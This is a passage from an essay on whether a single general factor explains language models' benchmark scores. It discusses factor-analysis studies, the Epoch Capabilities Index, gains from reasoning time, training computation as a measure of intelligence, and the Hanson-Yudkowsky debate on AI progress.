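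Ruan and colleagues found a still larger share with 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with the same recipe. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance, first factor or component |
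|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. Not every analysis finds just one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, who found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In Krakauer's data, scores for programming and for difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though this figure is based on very few models.

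The research group Epoch AI combines such scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty *D*, and assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and α determines how steep it is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. In this way, two models that never took the same test can still have a place on the same scale, much as two chess players who have never met can both have ratings.

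Ho and colleagues fitted the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. They say that no single number captures everything a model can do. The fit was good overall, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected at software engineering and worse than expected on a test that used images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on that test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variance in the index's data. Models that score high on a second, much weaker component tend to be good at using computers to complete tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this pattern as Claude's.

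By November 2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall.

### Why the factor might not be one ability

Suppose developers improve models' mathematics and their knowledge of law through separate work. Average scores on a test of each subject rise by 10 points a year, and researchers compare five yearly generations of models. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and a model that is good at mathematics is no more likely than any other to be good at law. Across the five generations, the two scores would still correlate at 0.67. With ten tests like these, a single factor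 would account for 70% of the variance, even though no ability affected more than one test.

Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and notes that the correlations tend to be higher when the models come from a wide range of years. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

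Krakauer tried to remove the effect by subtracting the steady improvement over time from every score. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor.

Shared training could explain much of the rest. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. Training a model on twice as much of the web gives it about twice as much text on law and on medicine, so its scores on both should rise, even if it learns them from different pages. Companies with large budgets can also afford larger models, more text and more specialists, so they could improve each ability by spending on it separately.

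Ilić and Gignac mention two further reasons why their factor was so strong. Their tests were unusually reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and they covered a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability. The factor's correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54, so size accounts for under a third of the variance in the factor if the relationship is linear.

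Epoch AI's article contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It treats the amount developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

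These observations fit a case between the two worlds. The experiments that changed only size or the amount of text show that a developer can improve many abilities at once without working on each. But the text already covered those abilities, and extra text on one subject helps that subject most. To measure how far the gains spread, researchers would need to test models on tasks unlike anything in their training, but outsiders seldom know what a company has trained its models on.

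### Giving a model more time

Developers can also increase the computation that a finished model uses to answer a question. A clear early example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It had a neural network that suggested good moves for a given position, and a search procedure that used the network to explore how the game might continue. DeepMind could turn the search off and have the system play the move the network rated highest.

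The network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185 without further training. In theory, a gap of that size means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt borrows psychologists' terms for this distinction. He uses "crystallised intelligence" for a system's performance with very little thinking, and "fluid intelligence" for how much it improves with all the thinking available to it. AlphaGo Zero's crystallised intelligence would be 3,055 points and its fluid intelligence 2,130.

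AlphaGo Zero's network and its search could be adjusted separately after training, but they were not independent. Search helps much less when the network suggests poor moves. During training, the network also learned to imitate the moves that the search had chosen, so it gradually absorbed what the search had found. This resembles mutualism in people, where one ability helps another to grow.

Language models think longer by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Many developers now let users choose how much of this reasoning a model does. In January 2025, OpenAI published results for three settings of a small model, o3-mini:

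| Test | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| Postgraduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 71% | 77% | 80% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 13.0% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

More time helped greatly with mathematics, somewhat with science and hardly at all with recalling facts. Someone who doesn't know where a minor painter was born can't work it out by thinking longer, and the model couldn't either. The parameters were the same in every column, so differences in knowledge can't explain these results.

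Other models show the same pattern. In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions, asking the models either to answer directly or to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and formal logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

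Extra time can also make answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple problems with distracting details. For example, someone has an apple and an orange, and there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. How many fruits do they have? Some models became more likely to get such questions wrong as they reasoned for longer, because their reasoning brought in the irrelevant probability. People also sometimes talk themselves out of a right answer. Newer models may resist this particular distraction.

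Changing a model's size or reasoning time is another way to test whether the abilities behind a general score change together. Ho and colleagues gave nearly equal capability scores to two OpenAI models: 2.16 to o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length, and 2.09 to GPT-4.5, a very large model that answers directly. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year on this scale. By OpenAI's figures, o1-mini solved about 64% of competition mathematics problems and GPT-4.5 about 37%, but GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of questions about obscure facts and o1-mini 7.6%.

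The two also differ in training, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, someone who knew only that each had a capability of about 2.1 could not have predicted which would be better at mathematics. Developers can raise a general score through either size or reasoning, so it is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, although both ways of raising it are usually beneficial.

Krakauer found hints of the same split across models. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, most of which differed mainly in size and training, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four tests. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, including reasoning models, it accounted for 64%, and a second component seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. But the later group contained only four models, so the change could easily be due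 to chance.

### Computation as the local unit of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed in 2023 that the computation used in training could serve as a unit of intelligence for language models. He compared it to measuring wealth in dollars. A dollar buys different things in different countries and decades, but within one place and time the person with more dollars is generally richer. Likewise, a model trained with more computation should be more intelligent, as long as developers build the same general kind of network and follow the best current practice. Barak was not proposing a universal scale for ranking people, elephants and GPT-4 together.

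Ruan and colleagues provide good evidence for this local version. Within each family of models, the general component of ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, the same form as Altman's rule about resources. But the lines differed between families, because some training recipes produced more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

The same amount of computation also achieves more over time as algorithms improve. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of predictive accuracy about every eight months. At that rate, a model could match one from four years earlier with 1/64 of the computation. Ho and colleagues later used benchmark scores instead and found somewhat faster but broadly similar progress.

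Barak could reply that a currency can suffer inflation and still be a useful measure within a single year. The condition about best practice is harder to defend. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same kind of network and the same amount of computation, and Gopher's developers followed the best practice of their time, yet Chinchilla was clearly better. If "best practice" includes whatever later proves to work better, no result could count against the proposal.

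Specialised training raises a different difficulty, because models trained with the same amount of computation can differ in ability at a given task. The models that read more code, for example, became better at code. Barak knew that fine-tuning, a shorter period of further training for a particular purpose, could let a model compete with one that had used about 100 times more computation. He described this as a gain in usefulness rather than intelligence, because developers spent over 99.9% of the training steps on the original task of predicting text. That proportion has since fallen. In July 2025, xAI said that it had trained its model Grok 4 to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, on the same scale as its original training.

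Barak's unit also doesn't count the computation used for each answer, which made a large difference to the performance of o3-mini and AlphaGo Zero. Computation is better understood as an input whose effect depends on which system uses it and for what.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky got right

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicted that future machines would get their broad abilities mainly from computing resources and a vast amount of content, and that general advances in architecture would be "minor additions".

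This forecast about computing was better than Yudkowsky's. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996. He thought algorithms would matter far more than hardware. But much of the progress since 2012 came from running neural networks, an old idea, on more and more chips. Yudkowsky has since suggested that this happened because researchers were not clever enough to find a way that needed less computing power, which may be true but is hard to test.

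Hanson also expected AI projects to settle on similar designs and share improvements, while Yudkowsky expected each project's discoveries to stay mostly within that project. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of one design, the Transformer, and a published improvement to it can help everyone who uses it.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to build a machine's knowledge by having people enter millions of facts by hand. Hanson had praised it, but Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of understanding the world, and language models have since far surpassed it. Hanson also gave slightly better odds to computer copies of human brains than to AI that people program directly, but nobody has yet produced such a copy.

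Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a good learning method can do without the knowledge people have accumulated. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models are a fairer test because they are so broad, and they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This supports Hanson's view that content is important, but the models learned it through a general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

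Architecture is the hardest point to judge. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected, and that Hanson's view didn't allow for such a system. Yudkowsky's supporters can point to the Transformer as a single insight that improved work on language, images and speech. Hanson's supporters can reply that Yudkowsky had predicted a few deep insights, not a simple network trained on a huge amount of data. They can also note that Sam Altman attributed GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor to many small improvements, though others think most of that advantage came from more computation.

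People who know the field disagree about whether AI would have progressed more if researchers in 2008 had received today's chips without the Transformer, or the Transformer without the chips. Each is much more useful with the other, so there may be no good answer to how much of AI's progress is due to architecture.

Hanson seems to have been closer to right about what machines would need, and Yudkowsky about how general a single learning method could be. Engineers did not have to write the thousands of modules that Hanson described in 2014, or improve each one by hand. A trained network may still contain thousands of specialised parts, because a simple design can learn a complicated set of skills.

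Scott Alexander's claim that large general learners beat hand-built systems has held up well. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, who joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander says critics had treated "intelligence" as a fantasy, as if someone hoped to build a car by adding horsepower without bothering about pistons. OpenAI succeeded with an approach close to the one those critics dismissed.

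But his argument is stronger against people who wanted to write expert knowledge into programs than against the view that each ability needs its own supply of examples. A company that wants its model to be better at chemistry no longer has to write down the rules of chemistry, but it may still have to pay chemists for problems and solutions.
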